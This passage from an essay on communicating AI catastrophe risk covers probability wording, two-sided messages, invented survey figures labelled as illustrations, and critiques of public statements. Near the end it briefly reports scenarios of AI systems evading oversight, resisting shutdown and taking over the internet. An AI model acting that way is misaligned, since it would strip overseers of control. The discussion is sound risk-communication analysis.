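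*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that showing a numerical range with a probability word helps readers interpret it as intended. The experiment tested 924 people on sentences from American intelligence reports. When the range appeared in brackets, readers' own ranges overlapped with the official ones by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw only the word. A link to a table of definitions and a note that appeared under the cursor helped much less. In an earlier study by Budescu, participants opened such a table only about one time in eight. A definition of "extinction" in an appendix would probably get as little attention.

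Words are least reliable for describing small probabilities, and the chance of extinction may be small. Drug regulators in the European Union use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, 100 times the top of the official range. Under the IPCC's definitions, a writer could also call both a 9% chance and the superforecasters' 0.38% "very unlikely", though the first is about 24 times the second.

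Experts also differ in what they mean by probability words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Weather forecasters in Southeast Asia tended to choose higher likelihood categories for more severe events, according to *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*. If AI researchers do the same, a researcher who writes "a real possibility of extinction" could mean a lower probability than when they write "a real possibility of job losses".

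Researchers disagree about whether to combine words and numbers or drop the words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten trials on the side effects of medicines and found that numbers gave people more accurate impressions than words did. One trial hinted that adding a word to the number weakened this benefit, although the review advises caution about that result. For AI, the simplest course is to give the number without an adjective.

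### Two-sided messages

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its position, while a two-sided message also gives arguments against it. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* distinguishes two-sided messages that rebut the opposing arguments from those that don't. Kerr and colleagues describe a solid body of research in which people trust two-sided messages more than one-sided ones, other things being equal.

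It is less clear whether such messages persuade better. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* describes an experiment in which people believed a correction of a false health claim slightly more if it acknowledged the opposing argument before refuting it. *Environmental Concern Priming and Social Acceptance of Sustainable Technologies* calls the evidence mixed, particularly for technologies the public has not yet formed a view on. Battiston and colleagues ran the one relevant experiment on AI, in which a balanced speech raised demand for political action but lowered willingness to sign a petition.

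"Paradise or extinction" makes two predictions and gives no argument against either, so it is not a two-sided message in this sense. A two-sided warning would include the best reason to doubt it, for example that current models pick up humanlike motives from human writing, and then explain why the writer is still worried.

### Six practices

The first practice is to name the outcomes between the extremes, because people given only two outcomes can judge them closer to equally likely. The evidence for this comes from questions about weather, stocks and cars, so applying it to AI is an inference. Naming more outcomes makes the text longer, and splitting a total probability into parts can make it seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* attributes this second problem partly to a small number of people who gave very low answers, and reports that helping people understand the figures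 reduced the effect. Writers should therefore state the total chance of catastrophe beside its parts.

Every estimate also needs a defined event and a deadline. Among AI forecasters, a worried group and a sceptical group were far apart on the risk by 2100, but much closer on a wider set of disasters over 1,000 years. Nobody has tested whether definitions improve the public's understanding. A narrow definition of extinction leaves out a permanent loss of human control, while a broad one that includes it may lead readers to think everyone dies. Giving separate figures for extinction and loss of control avoids both problems but takes up space.

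Writers should say what they assume about policy, because an estimate that assumes nobody will intervene, like the Harvard audience's, can be much higher than the same person's overall estimate. Readers may forget the assumption when they repeat the number. Putting the assumption and the number in the same clause might help, though no experiment has tested this for AI.

Researchers and institutions should state the probability of a scenario as both a percentage and odds, such as "5%, or 1 in 20", with a range and a source. People give very different estimates in the two formats, so showing both should make either one harder to misread, though this is an inference from evidence on how people answer questions, not how they read. Some readers may think 1 in 50 is a bigger risk than 1 in 20 because 50 is the bigger number, so comparisons are safer with the same denominator, such as "2 in 100"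 and "5 in 100".

A range's reliability also depends on who gave the estimates. "Experts say 0.5% to 8%" could refer to three people or to 3,000, so the writer should say who the experts are, how many answered, and how many declined.

A description of a danger should include what could reduce it. Fear appeals about health had about twice the effect when they told people that the recommended action works. Roniger's experiment suggests that information about promising safety efforts can also raise support for AI regulation. But nobody can yet show that a treaty on AI would work, so an honest writer has to state the uncertainty about both the remedy and the danger, even if this makes the message less effective. A writer who thinks nothing would help should say so.

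The last practice, disclosing interests, has the weakest evidence. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* notes that experts may have conflicts of interest and frequently disagree, so their advice alone isn't enough. Many people already suspect that AI leaders' warnings are marketing. Disclosure gives readers a better basis for judging that, but none of the experiments above tested its effect, and readers might use it to dismiss a sound argument. Campaigners and academics should also disclose their interests, including donors, books and research grants.

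### One sentence rewritten three ways

A writer needs estimates to rewrite the sentence "By the end of the century, AI will have given humanity paradise or driven it extinct." The estimates below are invented for illustration. In the imaginary survey they come from, 150 of the 600 AI researchers invited each divided 100% probability among five states of the world in 2100.

| State of the world in 2100 | Average chance under present laws | Average chance with compulsory safety tests |
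|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) | 2% | 1% |
| Permanent loss of human control, with survivors | 3% | 2% |
| A disaster from which societies are still recovering | 15% | 12% |
| Uneven prosperity | 60% | 65% |
| Near-universal health and abundance | 20% | 20% |

The first two rows add up to 5% under present laws, and the middle half of the researchers' answers for that total ran from 0.5% to 8%. A research paper could report the results like this:

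> Of 600 AI researchers invited, 150 estimated the chances of five outcomes for the world in 2100. Assuming that present laws continue, their average estimates were 2% (1 in 50) for human extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people alive, and 3% for a permanent loss of human control with survivors. The combined chance is 5% (1 in 20), and the middle half of answers ran from 0.5% to 8%. They gave 15% to a disaster from which societies were still recovering, 60% to uneven prosperity and 20% to near-universal health and abundance. Assuming compulsory safety tests, they put the combined chance of extinction or loss of control at 3%. These figures are opinions about events without precedent, and researchers who did not reply may think differently. One of the four authors owns shares in an AI company.

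An invented company called Northlight could use the same survey in a public statement:

> Northlight sells AI systems and earns more when people trust them, so readers should check what follows against the original survey. AI may help cure diseases and raise incomes, though some people could lose their jobs while others grow rich. It could also cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people. AI researchers put the chance of this by 2100 at 5%, or 1 in 20, if present laws continue. Half of them gave figures between 0.5% and 8%. The researchers put it at 3% if governments make safety tests compulsory. Northlight supports compulsory tests, including for its own systems.

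A government briefing has to help ministers choose:

> Ministers need to decide whether to make safety tests compulsory, at a cost of about £50 million a year. AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 at 5 in 100 without the tests and 3 in 100 with them. Confidence in both figures is low, because they are opinions and three-quarters of the researchers invited to give one did not reply. The most sceptical quarter of those who replied put the chance without tests at 0.5 in 100 or less. If they are right, and tests reduce the chance by the same proportion as in the main estimate, the tests would lower it by no more than 0.2 in 100. Researchers think uneven prosperity is the likeliest future, at 60 in 100 without tests and 65 in 100 with them, so ministers will need a policy on lost jobs whatever they decide about the tests. The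 officials who wrote this briefing own no shares in AI companies.

Of the three texts, only Northlight's recommends a policy. That is acceptable because the company says what it wants and what it stands to gain, and gives readers the figures they need to disagree. The briefing applies the same two-fifths reduction to the sceptics' estimate so that ministers can see whether the decision depends on whose estimate is right.

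All three texts are too long for a headline. Headline writers could instead write "Researchers see a 5% chance that AI ends human life or human control by 2100 under present laws", which is two words longer than the original sentence. It keeps the event, the deadline, the number, its source and the assumption about policy. The next sentence can give the range and the more likely futures.

Researchers could test the rewrites by showing each person one version, then asking what chance the surveyed researchers gave to extinction or loss of control under present laws. The correct answer, 5%, is the benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% correct in one group and 55% in another, the test would need about 170 people per group.

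### How existing statements measure up

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 doesn't follow most of the six practices. It gives no probability or date, and it names no outcome other than extinction and no policy that would help. Its defenders can fairly reply that the aim was to show how many prominent people shared a concern, and that those people would never have agreed on a number. The statement also doesn't mislead anyone about the probability, because it doesn't give one. It works as a recommendation, and the organisers could have linked it to a page with the signatories' individual estimates.

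Manifestos do worse, because they make predictions. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the investor Marc Andreessen's belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and MIRI's claim that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". Andreessen's claim has no condition. The only condition in MIRI's is the word "misaligned", and anyone who overlooks it will read the claim as a prediction about every superintelligence. The condition would be harder to miss as a full clause, such as "if developers fail to give a superintelligence safe goals".

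Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development is better. His forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet includes a deadline and a scale of damage, so by late 2027 anyone will be able to check whether it happened. He also says what he thinks would help. But he says only that this "could" happen, which is compatible with a 1% chance or a 60% chance. On stage a year earlier, he did the opposite and gave exact percentages for vaguely described outcomes.

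Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and prominent campaigner, has made statements that differ in how much they tell the public. In the UN panel's July 2026 press release, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but it would be true whether the chance was 0.001% or 90%. In September he told a meeting at the UN that it is "almost certain" there will be AIs able to get through our defences if capabilities continue to grow and nobody solves alignment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He stated his conditions clearly but gave no timeframe. "Almost certain" means 99% to 100% on the European Food Safety Authority's scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* presents alongside those of the IPCC and NATO, but Bengio may have meant something looser.

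Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026 and is the closest of these texts to the informing model. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that more than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content, and that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report sets out scenarios and forecasts but makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio made his persuasive case separately, telling the UN Security Council on 23 September that it faced an "unprecedented threat", as he records in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Keeping informing and persuading in separate documents is good practice, although sceptics who have heard the speech may still trust the report less.

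The passage on loss of control follows several of the practices. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it says that AI systems might escape anyone's control if they learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, and that experts' views of the likelihood "vary widely". That phrase is accurate, but it could describe a range from 1% to 5% or from 0.1% to 99%. Figures such as the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 would show readers how wide one such disagreement is. The experts could also estimate how much each safeguard would lower the risk without recommending any, just as a doctor can say how well a drug works and leave the choice to the patient.
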